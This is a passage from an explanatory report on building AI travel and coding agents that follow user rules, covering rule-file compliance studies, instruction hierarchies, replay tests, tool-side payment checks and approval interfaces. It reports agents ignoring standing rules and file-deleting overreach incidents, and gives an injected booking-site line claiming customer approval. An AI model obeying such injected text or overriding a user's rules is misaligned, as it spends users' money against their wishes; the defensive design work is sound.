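Most users will rely on a sentence in a memory or settings file, and the best evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents. Developers give these agents files of project rules, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to read at the start of each session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared such rules with what agents did in 268 real projects. They had a language model write a program to check each rule, then ran that program on the changes agents made while the rule was in force.

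They could check 2,053 rules. On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the changes it applied to, but few rules were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules every time and 37.3% of them never. Part of this split comes from small samples, since half of the rules applied to three changes or fewer. But among rules that applied to at least five changes, agents still followed 86.2% either always or never. Seeing an agent follow several rules is therefore weak evidence that it will follow another.

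The 59.8% is a rough figure. When Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the checking programs, 27 didn't correctly test the rule. Some treated an example in the rule as a requirement, which understates compliance. Many programs also passed a change when they found nothing relevant in it, which overstates compliance. The researchers call their figure for non-compliance a minimum because of this second error, but the first has the opposite effect, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The researchers also couldn't tell whether an agent would have done the same thing without the rule.

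In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Code to begin every function, a named block of code, with a particular comment. In the main set of runs without the instruction, it added the comment to none of 524 functions. With the instruction, it usually added the comment to between 60% and 68% of functions, so the instruction clearly had an effect, but Claude Code often didn't follow it.

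The layout of the file made little difference. Compliance was 60.0% when the file had 25 lines and 64.0% when it had 500, and it was about the same whether or not a second file contradicted the instruction. The task made a bigger difference. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new page of charts and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar.

Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with each further function lowering the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that starts at 70% would be at about 57% ten functions later. McMillan hadn't planned to test for this pattern and noticed it while analysing the data. The decline was also uneven. In one type of file on the charts task, compliance fell from 98% for the first three functions in a session to 14% for those after the fifteenth, while in other types it stayed high. Most of these results come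 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A later model, Opus 4.7, complied in about 82% of the functions it wrote, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code, so the change of model may not fully explain the difference.

Whether a rule forbids or requires something may also affect how reliably a system follows it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that in three of the four models with detailed data, compliance with prohibitions fell over long conversations while compliance with requirements held steady. The rules tested concerned formatting, such as avoiding bullet points, and rules about purchases might work differently. Still, a builder could try storing the traveller's "never" as a requirement, such as "Before every payment, state the refund terms, and get a yes if there is no full refund."

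### Why asking the agent about the rule proves little

A user who doubts that the program will keep following a rule may ask whether it remembers the rule. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether the answer indicates that the model will follow the rule. They gave seven models a standing rule, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and continued the conversation without mentioning it again. They then made two copies of the conversation, giving the model its next task in one and asking it to restate the rule in the other.

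Depending on the model, between 62.4% and 100% of the answers completed the task and followed the rule. In 88.6% of the failures examined, the model could still state the rule correctly. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the weakest of the seven models, the figure was 84.4%. If the program states the rule correctly, the traveller can therefore conclude that the rule is still in its memory, but not that the program will act on it.

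Conditional rules, such as "Ask me if the ticket is non-refundable", were the hardest of the five types to keep, although the difference was small (88.6% on average, compared with 93.7% for remembering facts). Zhu and Yuan, unlike McMillan, found almost no average decline during their main test, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. But an agent planning a trip through four cities could take many more than twelve steps before it pays for anything.

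### Whose instruction prevails

The program also takes instructions from the developer, which trains the underlying model, and the operator, the business that builds a product on it. Suppose the operator is a company that provides the travel program to its staff and has instructed it to book the cheapest ticket under €100 without interrupting the traveller. The traveller's new rule contradicts that instruction whenever the cheapest ticket is non-refundable.

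The leading developers publish documents on how their models should handle such conflicts. In the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the operator's instructions and then the user's. (OpenAI calls the operator the "developer".) Defaults that operators and users can change come last. If two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the later one normally prevails.

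Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but this order isn't absolute. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users and decide how much of its behaviour users may change, but they can't turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should also be less wary of requests to be more careful, such as the traveller's rule, than of requests to lift a restriction.

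Under both documents, the company's instruction would normally prevail if the company is paying for the ticket. If the traveller is paying, the program would be spending their money against their stated wishes, which is much harder to defend. Under both, models should also treat text from web pages and tools as information, not commands. For example, the program should not count the sentence "The customer has approved this fare" on a booking site as approval. OpenAI and Anthropic revise these documents, so a builder should check the version for the model in use.

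In practice, models don't always follow this order. When two instructions conflicted in *IH-Benchmark* (2026), models on average followed the operator's over the user's in 84.6% of cases, and the user's over one that arrived through a tool in 69.6%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over format, wording and style. Some favoured the operator's instruction, some favoured the user's, and for others the source made no difference. A builder who needs a particular order should therefore test it on the model in use, or resolve the conflict in code before the instructions reach the model.

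### Refusing a change

A program that can't accept a change has to tell the user. Silence would be worse than a refusal, because the traveller would stop checking tickets, thinking the program was doing it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why. OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short.

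For the company's travel program, a useful refusal might be: "I can't save that rule. Your company has set me to book the cheapest ticket under €100 without asking. I can still ask you about tickets that cost €100 or more, and your travel desk can change the setting." This tells the traveller what the program will keep doing, who decided it, which part of the request is possible and who can change the setting. If the company wants to keep its settings private, the program can leave out the reason but should still state that it will buy non-refundable tickets without asking.

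The program should also distinguish between a change that someone has forbidden and one that it can't make reliably. If only a language model enforces the rule, an honest answer would be "I'll save this, but I sometimes miss such rules, so check the ticket before you travel." If the builder has measured how often the program misses the rule, the program should give the figure.

### From a request to a tested change

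If nobody has given the program a conflicting instruction and the traveller pays for the tickets, the program can handle the request in six steps.

1. *The user states the change.* "Never buy a non-refundable ticket without asking me."
2. *The program restates it, with its scope and exceptions.* "From now on, on every trip, I'll ask before I pay for any ticket that you can't cancel for a full refund. If you don't answer, I won't buy it. Is that right?"
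3. *It shows past cases that would have come out differently.* It searches its records and finds that 9 of the last 40 bookings were non-refundable. Two of these were €4 tickets for an airport bus.
4. *It tests the change* by replaying those 40 bookings with the new rule in place.
5. *It records the change*, including the exact wording, who asked for it, the date, where the rule is stored and the test result.
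6. *It offers a way back*, such as a switch next to the rule in a list of standing instructions.

The restatement establishes whether the user is asking for something once or setting a lasting rule. Zhu and Yuan illustrate the difference with restaurants. "Find a Spanish restaurant" is complete once the program has found one, while "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" still applies to the next answer. The traveller's "never" clearly sets a lasting rule, but it leaves unclear whether a ticket with a €10 cancellation fee counts as refundable. Under the program's restatement, such a ticket is not refundable, and the traveller can object.

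Past cases can reveal exceptions that a restatement doesn't bring to mind. Few people would think of the airport bus when considering refunds, but seeing it in a list might lead the traveller to exempt tickets under €10. Suppose this traveller keeps the rule simple and doesn't add the exemption. The list shows only what the rule would do if the program followed it perfectly, so the program also needs the replays.

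Before saving a change the user asked for, the program can look for a smaller one that might meet their need. For example, a traveller who wants refunds only for work trips shouldn't have to answer questions about holidays.

The way to undo a change depends on the kind of change. Deleting a standing instruction is easy, but reversing further training means restoring a saved copy of the earlier model. Neither undoes what the program did in the meantime. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves an agent's working context and its environment together, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it has learned. This suits an environment that the builder controls, such as a folder of code, but it can't undo actions outside that environment, such as paying for a train ticket.

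### The 40-booking test

The builder replays the 40 bookings using recorded tickets and prices, with a stand-in for the payment tool. The program passes a non-refundable booking if it asks and waits for an answer before sending a payment request. These are the invented results:

| | Program asked | Program didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| 9 non-refundable tickets | 8 | 1 |
| 31 refundable tickets | 3 | 28 |

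The program did the right thing in 36 of the 40 bookings, or 90%, but a program that never asked would have scored 78%. The builder should report unnecessary questions and missed questions separately, since an unnecessary question takes the traveller a few seconds to answer, while a missed one could cost the price of a ticket.

The program asked in 8 of 9 cases, a rate of 89%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 98%. Even if the true rate is 89%, the program has only about a 35% chance of getting through the next nine non-refundable purchases without a miss. A result of 9 out of 9 would still have been compatible with a miss rate of up to about 30%.

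As with the cancelled train, detecting a 1% failure rate takes about 300 relevant cases, which here means over 1,300 ordinary bookings. Replaying mostly non-refundable bookings would be quicker, with a smaller sample of refundable ones to count needless questions. The 3 needless questions in 31 bookings are a rate of about 10%, with an interval from about 3% to 25%.

The builder should also replay the same bookings without the rule, as McMillan did with his comment. If the program already asked about 7 of the 9 non-refundable tickets, the rule has changed little, and the traveller should know that. Some of the replays should put the purchase at the end of a long session, when the program may be less likely to follow the rule.

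Reading the four failures can be more useful than refining the percentages. Suppose that in the missed case, the traveller had written "just get me there" an hour earlier and the program took this as approval. Suppose also that in the three needless cases, the refund terms were on a separate page that the program hadn't opened. The builder could require the traveller to approve a specific ticket and have the program open the terms before it asks. Both fixes need a new test, preferably on other bookings, because a builder can easily adjust the wording until it works only on these 40.

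### The same rule in the booking tool

Alternatively, the builder can put the rule in the tool that makes the payment. The language model chooses a ticket and calls the tool, which then follows fixed steps:

1. Look up the refund terms in the seller's data, ignoring the model's description of the ticket.
2. If the ticket is fully refundable, pay.
3. If it isn't, or if the terms are missing, look for the user's approval of this ticket at this price.
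4. If there is no approval, don't pay, and send the user a question with buttons for yes and no.

The user must give the approval by pressing the button. If the model could give it instead, the program that mistook "just get me there" for consent would pass the error on to the tool.

| On the same 40 bookings | Asked about the 9 non-refundable tickets | Asked needlessly about the other 31 |
|---|---|---|
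| Standing instruction only | 8 | 3 |
| Check in the tool, correct data | 9 | 0 |
| Check in the tool, terms missing for two refundable tickets | 9 | 2 |
| Both, correct data | 9 | 3 |

The last row assumes that the model goes on asking as before. The check catches the purchase the model missed, but it can't stop the model from asking needlessly. The builder could fix this by telling the model that the booking tool handles approval. It may still be worth telling the model about the traveller's preference, so that it looks for refundable tickets from the start and the traveller doesn't have to keep pressing "no".

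The check can also fail. If the seller wrongly lists a ticket as refundable, the tool will buy it without asking. "Refundable" might also mean that the traveller gets a voucher instead of money. If the model can also use a web browser with the traveller's card details saved in it, it can buy a ticket without going through the tool. The builder should therefore keep the card details only in the tool.

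These failures are easier to find than the model's, because the same data always produce the same result. The builder can cover most of them with a few tests: a refundable ticket, a non-refundable one, one with missing terms, one whose price rises after approval, and a case where the model's output states that the user has agreed. Neither the length of the conversation nor a new version of the language model affects the check.

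A builder could have a language model write such checks for each traveller from the traveller's own sentences. Voria and colleagues found that nearly three in ten of the checking programs they inspected were wrong, which suggests that a person should review the checks. For example, if the traveller had written "Never buy a non-refundable ticket, like that €90 train, without asking me", a faulty check might cover only trains.

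Many instructions can't be checked by a program. Voria and colleagues started with 14,902 statements from project files, and at most 44% were explicit, told the agent to do something specific and left a trace that a program could look for. "Choose the scenic route if there's time" would not meet those criteria. The traveller has to rely on the model to follow such preferences, but if it doesn't, they miss a view rather than lose €90.

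## Building the interface that takes the questions

The interface has to send each question to the method that can answer it. A traveller who types "What else is there?" doesn't need to know that the answer comes from a ticket search, or that "Would you ask me first?" requires a replay. The interface also has to leave the traveller enough attention for the few decisions that matter.

### Menus, free text, suggestions and editable plans

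A fixed menu puts a short list of questions next to each ticket. The program can't misread a question the traveller has clicked, and the list shows what the program can answer. But travellers can ask only what the builder foresaw, and menus grow quickly. Four questions about each of ten tickets make 40 entries.

Free text lets people use their own words and ask about several things at once. But the program may misread their questions, and an empty text box gives no hint of what to ask. In a pilot for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, people without planning expertise often struggled to formulate questions. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked only a narrow range of questions.

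The researchers responded by adding suggested questions. A language model generates one to three questions from the user's current goals and the conversation so far, and these appear as buttons above the text box. The suggestions make asking easier, but they also influence what people ask.

With an editable plan, the traveller can change a step directly, for example by replacing "Book the train" with "Book the flight". This is quick for someone who already knows what they want. The edit alone doesn't show its consequences, so the program should update the price, arrival time and refund terms after each change. Otherwise the traveller would learn more by asking "Why not the flight?"

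A builder can combine these. The travel program could have buttons for the questions that matter most before a payment, a text box for everything else, and a plan that the traveller can edit.

### From a typed question to an answer

Suppose the program has picked the €90 train, the traveller's limit is €100, and the traveller types, "How could I get one I can cancel?" An interface like the one in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* would handle this in five steps.

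1. *Recognise the question type.* A language model picks from a fixed list. Here the type is "How can I get this?"
2. *Identify what the question is about.* "One I can cancel" matches a goal the program already has, a refundable ticket. If nothing matches, another language model writes a new goal in the planner's formal language. "Never bring kids shopping", for instance, becomes a condition that must hold throughout the plan.
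3. *Send the question to the component that can compute the answer.* The conflict calculation returns the €100 limit as the goal to give up.
4. *Put the result into words.* "You'd have to go over your €100 limit."
5. *Keep the context for follow-ups.* If the traveller asks "Why?", the program still has the conflict between the limit and the refund.

Before it answers, the interface also shows how it has interpreted the question. In an example about deliveries, the user asks for one package to arrive before another, and the program's restatement includes both destinations, so a user who had a different address in mind would notice.

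The language model that writes the answer receives both the conflicts and the corrections, even if the question called for only one of them, so it can answer many follow-up questions without a new calculation. The researchers keep a separate conversation history for each version of the plan, which reduces the risk of mixing up answers about different versions.

Deciding whether a question is a follow-up is a likely source of errors. Suppose the traveller asks next, "What if I could spend €130?" The stored result shows only that a refundable ticket conflicts with a €100 limit, so a language model might wrongly answer that €130 is enough when the flight costs €140. A safe rule is to run a new calculation whenever the question contains a new number, ticket or condition.

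With some questions, such as "What if my train is cancelled?", the user could want either a forecast or a self-prediction. If the program has both, it can give them in two sentences. If it has only one, it should make clear which question it is answering.

### What to log for each question

The travel program needs several components to answer the four questions, and each depends on different records.

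| Question | What computes the answer | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| "What else could you do?" | Ticket search and feasibility check | Each search with its time and filters, the tickets found, which ones the program compared, and by what measure |
| "What will happen if you do that?" | World model, past trips or dry run | The forecast, its source and assumptions, the action it concerned, and the outcome |
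| "What would you do if...?" | Readable rules or replay | The whole situation before each decision, including replies from tools, with the model version, instructions and settings |
| "How do I get you to...?" | Conflict calculation or a test of the change | The wording of each change, who made it and when, the test results, and what the program did each time the change applied |

Keeping the records needed for replay takes the most work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which people supervise agents that browse the web and run code. The prototype stores the conversation in a database and regularly saves the agents' internal state so that users can resume a session. A builder could start replays from similar snapshots, but would also have to save what each website returned, since content such as prices may have changed by the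 time of the replay.

The interface needs its own log of the user's exact words, the question type and topic the program recognised, the component it used, the raw result and the final answer. If the traveller gets a wrong answer, the builder can find the step that failed. Without the raw result, a faulty calculation looks the same as a correct one that the language model worded badly. The log contains itineraries and other people's names, so the builder should decide before launch how long to keep it and who can read it.

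### When no component can answer

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, the language model that interprets the questions replies directly when it can't understand a question or when the system doesn't support it. Its instructions make a direct reply the default whenever the user's intent is unclear. They also state that the model has no access to the plan or to how much the user values each goal, which should make it less likely to make up answers about either.

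A warning like this may not always work, so a builder can also give the program a set reply for each situation:

- The question is unclear: "Do you mean what happens to your meeting, or what I'd do about a new ticket?"
- No component has the data: "I can't find out whether a table seat is free. The railway's help desk may know."
- The calculation didn't finish: "I ran out of time while looking for a refundable ticket, so there may still be one."
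- The calculation finished and the answer is no: "None of the tickets I found is both refundable and under €100."

A bare "I can't do that" would fit all four situations, so the traveller wouldn't know whether to rephrase the question, contact the railway, wait or give up. The builder should also keep a list of questions that no component could answer, to learn what users want that the system lacks.

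### Templates against a language model

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* reports a test of this kind of interface with 131 people recruited online. They planned a family's afternoon by choosing among 19 activities, such as homework, tennis and cooking dinner, many of which clashed. Each activity was worth one to three points, and the best possible plan scored 27. The program could explain which activities clashed, but it had no access to the point values, so it couldn't recommend which to drop.

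Participants watched a video and practised on a task with 8 goals, then had 15 minutes for the main task. They earned £4.20 plus a bonus of up to £5 based on their score. One group chose from a fixed set of questions and received template answers that listed every relevant conflict. The other group could type questions or click on suggestions, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, worded the answers.

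| Average per person | Templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Time taken | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |

The language-model group rated the explanations significantly more helpful on both questions, but its plans weren't significantly better. Ten people in that group and nine in the template group found the best plan. Given the published spread of scores, the 95% interval for the 0.3-point difference runs from about −1.2 to 1.8, so either a modest benefit or a small loss is possible.

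The language-model group asked half as many questions but got more information from each, because a single typed question could set off several calculations. On average, 11.4 questions led to 41.7 calculations. The program often suggested asking whether any other goals could be added while keeping the current ones, which checks every remaining activity at once, and people used that type of question far more than any other. A fixed menu could include a button for the same check, so the study doesn't show how much of the higher rating came from free language and how much from this one question.

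People who asked more questions tended to score higher in the language-model group (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no significant correlation in the template group (−0.16). The answers may have helped, but people keener to win the bonus may also have asked more questions and worked harder. The researchers kept only participants who had used the explanations at least once. They did not include a group without explanations because an earlier study had already found this kind of explanation better than none.

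The paper's total of 1,679 questions for the language-model group doesn't match its other figures, since 66 people asking an average of 11.4 questions each makes about 752. The larger number may include questions from the practice task or from people the researchers later excluded. If so, the paper's finding that 61.7% of the 1,679 questions were suggestions may not describe the main task.

The researchers reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the program had identified both the type and the topic correctly in 91, which gives a 95% interval of about 84% to 95%. Most of the errors were in routing, where the program asked for an unnecessary clarification or treated a question as a follow-up when it needed a new calculation.

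Accuracy on questions in people's own words could be lower than the overall 91%, because the program had written the suggested questions itself. If 62 of the 100 questions were suggestions and the program interpreted all of those correctly, it was right on only 29 of the other 38, or 76%.

The researchers did not measure whether the final wording was correct, and they switched off the part that writes new goals so that everyone had the same task. The 91% is therefore not the share of correct answers. If the wording was right 95% of the time, regardless of whether the system had read the question correctly, both steps would be correct for about 86% of answers. Ordinary code can catch some wording errors by checking that the answer names every goal in the computed result and no others.

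### Letting the user edit the plan

Magentic-UI shows its plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can rewrite the steps or type a request for changes, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. While the agents work, the user can pause them or take over the browser.

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the value of such help with a simulated user. On 162 questions that required web searches, files or code, agents running on GPT-4o were right 30.3% of the time by themselves and 51.9% of the time with a second copy of GPT-4o playing the user. But the simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each task, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Such a well-informed helper may add more than most users could.

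Twelve people then used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium tickets, all at the same time. They gave it a usability score of 74.6 out of 100, but only five agreed that they would like to use it often. Many edited the plan before it ran, usually to add preferences that the agents couldn't have inferred. Three were disappointed that the system didn't incorporate their changes. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which appears to describe the same sessions, all twelve worked for a large technology firm and were familiar with agents, so other people might find the system harder to use.

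Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, an editor for scientists in which each step of a plan is assigned to either the agent or the user. The user can run one step at a time, correct its result and then change the steps that follow. Sixteen researchers each did two tasks from their own work, one in Cocoa and one in an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent.

Participants found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat. Ratings for ease of use didn't differ significantly (4 and 4.5), and both systems scored 3.5 for general usefulness. They edited 28 of 86 steps (32.6%), although a table in the paper gives 36.5%. The chat had neither an editable plan nor editable results, so the study can't show which of the two made Cocoa easier to steer.

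Several participants changed their plans after seeing the result of an early step. A traveller might do the same if they learned that a refundable ticket costs only a little more. The travel program should therefore accept edits until it pays, not only before it starts searching.

More ways to edit don't necessarily lead to better plans. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 13 people at an industry research lab tried to repair faulty plans, drawn as diagrams of linked steps. In the basic version, participants could edit steps by hand or have a language model redo the whole plan. The full version also let them merge or split steps, or have the model rewrite only a selected part. Participants produced slightly better plans with the basic version, though merging and splitting reduced their mental effort.

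A separate test by He and colleagues suggests why rewriting one part of a plan is risky. They had a language model repair plans for solving maths problems and then ran the repaired plans.

| What the language model rewrote | Repaired plans that gave the right answer |
|---|---|
| The whole plan | 84.0% |
| The selected part, with the whole plan to read | 65.7% |
| The selected part, without seeing the rest | 54.5% |

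Rewriting the whole plan sometimes changed steps unrelated to the request. Rewriting only part of it avoided this, but the new part often didn't fit the rest. In the travel program, for example, replacing the train with a flight means the taxi must go to the airport instead of the station. After any edit, the program should check the whole plan and show the user every step that changed.

*Plover* (2026) presents an interface that keeps a proposed revision separate from the current plan, so the user can compare the two before accepting. Its designers had found that people struggled to track changes to a plan. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes what appears to be the same system and reports that its first author stepped in on 26 failed runs and improved 23. The system's developers treat this as an upper limit, since ordinary users wouldn't have an author's knowledge. *AgentClick* (2026)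 gives command-line agents screens where users can review and edit plans, and demonstrates this in three worked examples.

Magentic-UI also lets users save a plan and attach it to a similar task later. Unlike a standing instruction, a saved plan applies only to the tasks users attach it to.

### How often to interrupt

Magentic-UI asks for approval before taking actions the user couldn't reverse. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls without asking. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model judges each case. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar scheme that also depends on how much damage an error could do. The scheme blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and asks a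 person about the rest.

Half of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI thought it didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. Several wanted it to ask before payments. Three thought it was excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the travel program is about to buy the wrong €90 ticket, and a traveller who reads the request would notice 80% of such errors. The request then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × €90 = €3.60. If reading it takes 30 seconds and the traveller values their time at €30 an hour, that time costs €0.25, so the program should ask.

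A request to approve the shopping cart would add almost nothing, because the traveller could still catch the error at payment. It could even reduce the saving at payment from €3.60 to €1.80, if extra requests made the traveller less attentive and they noticed only 40% of errors there. The main harm of a needless request may be that it leaves the traveller less attentive to the next important one.

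Questions that clarify the task are different because an early answer can prevent wasted work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that looks for ambiguities before it carries out a plan and asks the user about any unresolved choice with real consequences. By default, it also reviews its results after 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of work. Magentic-UI's rule is that its agents ask for help only after trying to manage without it. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at this rule through informal testing, and they note that there is no clear signal for when to interrupt. Two of their participants preferred getting several questions at once. The travel program could ask about budget, refunds and arrival time together before it searches.

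### When people approve by habit

The 80% in the calculation assumes that the traveller reads the request. In a study by He and colleagues, checking declined within a single session, which lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. As participants grew tired, they began to accept plausible results they would have checked earlier, while their trust in the features that used a language model rose. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

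Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, for example because the user had turned off all requests. In 31, evidently including some of the same reports, the request told the user too little. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble.

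Some users who turn on automatic approval still watch what the agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong. That can work for code, which a developer can usually restore, but it is too late to step in once the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

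Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect, can reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%. But a sandbox can't contain a real payment. An "always allow" button also reduces requests, but it covers later situations the user may not have had in mind. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect.

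The remaining requests should describe what the action will do. A coding agent may ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. The travel program should ask, "Pay €90 for the 13:10 arrival? You can't get this money back." Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted a third choice besides yes and no, so the buttons could be "Pay €90", "Show other tickets" and "Don't buy".

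The builder can also log how long people take to respond. If the traveller usually approves within a second, they probably aren't reading the terms. For the same reason, the program shouldn't treat past approvals as evidence of a preference. After 20 quick approvals of non-refundable tickets, it might otherwise conclude that the traveller doesn't care about refunds and stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. If the program is to ask less often, it should first propose the new rule in words and let the traveller accept or reject it.

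## Testing whether the answers help people decide

An interface can send every question to the right component and still leave its users no better off. Suppose travellers can now ask the travel program all four questions before it pays. The builder could count any of three outcomes as success:

- *People like the answers.* They rate them as clear, helpful or trustworthy.
- *People can predict the program better.* They can tell in advance whether it would buy a replacement ticket without asking.
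- *People make better decisions.* They approve the tickets that suit them and refuse the others.

Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect, but two studies described earlier show that they can reveal little. Winikoff's contrastive explanations raised people's trust more clearly than their sense of understanding. In the planning study of 131 people, the answers rated more helpful didn't lead to significantly better plans.

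In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared all three outcomes. In some tests, people used explanations to predict what an AI system would decide, and in others they made the decisions themselves with the system's help. Results on the prediction task didn't carry over to the decision task, and people's ratings of trust and preference didn't predict how well they decided.

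Users can predict the travel program's choices without being able to judge whether to accept them, and vice versa. A traveller who knows that the program always books the cheapest ticket that arrives in time can predict every booking correctly. If missing the meeting would cost €5,000, that traveller could still wrongly approve the €90 train, because knowing the rule doesn't reveal the 8% risk. Another traveller who knows both risks could choose the flight without knowing how the program picks tickets.

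### The 2009 experiment on four kinds of answer

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) tested which explanations help people understand a system. More than 200 people saw examples of a simple system turning a few inputs into an output. One group saw only the examples. Each of the other groups also received one kind of automatically generated explanation: why the system gave this output, why it didn't give another, how to get a particular output, or what it would do if the inputs were different. Everyone then took a test on how the system worked.

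People who received "why" explanations understood the system best and trusted it more. Those who received "why not" explanations understood it less well but still performed adequately. "How to" and "what if" explanations had little effect.

This seems to conflict with the household robot study, where people rated questions about potential issues, most of them "what if" questions, as more important than "why" questions. One possible reason is that the 2009 test measured general understanding. Suppose a system has three inputs with ten possible values each, which makes 1,000 possible situations. The answer "because the first input was above 5" could tell a user what the system does in 500 of them, while a "what if" answer covers only one. People given "why" answers will therefore do better on a test with new situations. But a "what if" answer is enough for a traveller who only wants to know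 what the program would do about a cancelled train.

The system's simplicity may also have mattered. If a system has few inputs, one reason can reveal much of its policy. A language-model agent's stated reason for one choice may not hold for the next, so "why" answers could lose some of their advantage. But a "what if" answer also covers a smaller share of the situations a complex system can meet, so complexity alone wouldn't make "what if" the better question.

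A third possibility is that people rate a question by what they would do with the answer. Someone who learns that a robot would keep cooking during a kitchen fire can decide not to leave it unattended, even if they don't know how the robot works. Participants in the 2009 experiment had no such decision to make.

Neither study measured decisions, so the first and third explanations remain guesses, though they fit together well. A builder could test them by giving one group "why" answers and another "what if" answers. Both groups would take a quiz on new situations and then decide which purchases to approve. If the two explanations are right, the "why" group should do better on the quiz, and the "what if" group should do better on approvals that depend on the situations they asked about.

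### What passengers ask a self-driving car

People also have to think of the right question. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, studied this with passengers of a supposedly self-driving car. In their first study, 17 people each watched six 30-second videos filmed through a windscreen. Two showed a crash, two showed a near-crash and two showed neither. After each video, participants could type questions to the car, and a hidden researcher replied using experts' notes on the scene.

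Participants asked over 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups.

| What passengers wanted to do | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the car's status and surroundings | "Are your sensors working?" | 15.5% |
| Check a guess about what had happened | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" | 18.5% |
| Challenge a decision | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" | 18.5% |
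| Deal with the aftermath and regain trust | "How will you get out of the snow?" | 23.9% |
| Learn what the car can do and how it works | "How often can you detect road signs?" | 23.3% |

Participants rarely asked explicit "what if" or "why not" questions, but they often had alternatives in mind. One asked whether the car could have pulled into the right lane instead of the centre lane. Others told it to slow down or pull over, much like the people who gave commands to the household robots. Each main question led to three or four follow-ups on average.

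The second study tested whether answers improved understanding. It had 83 new participants, though the published statistics appear to cover only 74. Everyone watched six crashes and near-crashes and took a multiple-choice quiz after each. One group received no explanation. A second read a fixed text in which the car described the event. A third could question a language model, GPT-3, which had the experts' notes. The fourth got both the text and the language model.

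| What participants received | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| Videos only | 56.7 |
| Answers to their own questions | 58.3 |
| Fixed text | 65.1 |
| Fixed text and answers | 65.1 |

Both groups with the fixed text did significantly better than the other two. Being able to ask questions did not significantly improve scores, either alone or combined with the text. The groups were small, so a modest benefit is still possible.

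About 95% of the language model's answers about the events were correct, so its accuracy doesn't explain this result. But only 42% of the questions from the group without the text were about the events, so participants could have missed facts they needed for the quiz. "What if" tools might have the same limit, because their usefulness depends on which situations people think to try.

The quiz also favoured the fixed text, because the researchers based both on the same expert notes. Someone who had read that the airbag hadn't deployed could answer from memory. The footage came from a study of human drivers, so some of the reasons given for the car's behaviour were human lapses of attention. The results show how well people learned what happened in each scene, not how well they understood a real self-driving system. They also don't show whether passengers would make better choices, since participants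 had no control over the car.

It would make sense for the travel program to show the price, arrival time, refund terms and risk before the traveller asks anything. The traveller can then ask about whatever is particular to their situation.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

A more direct test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the system will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find.

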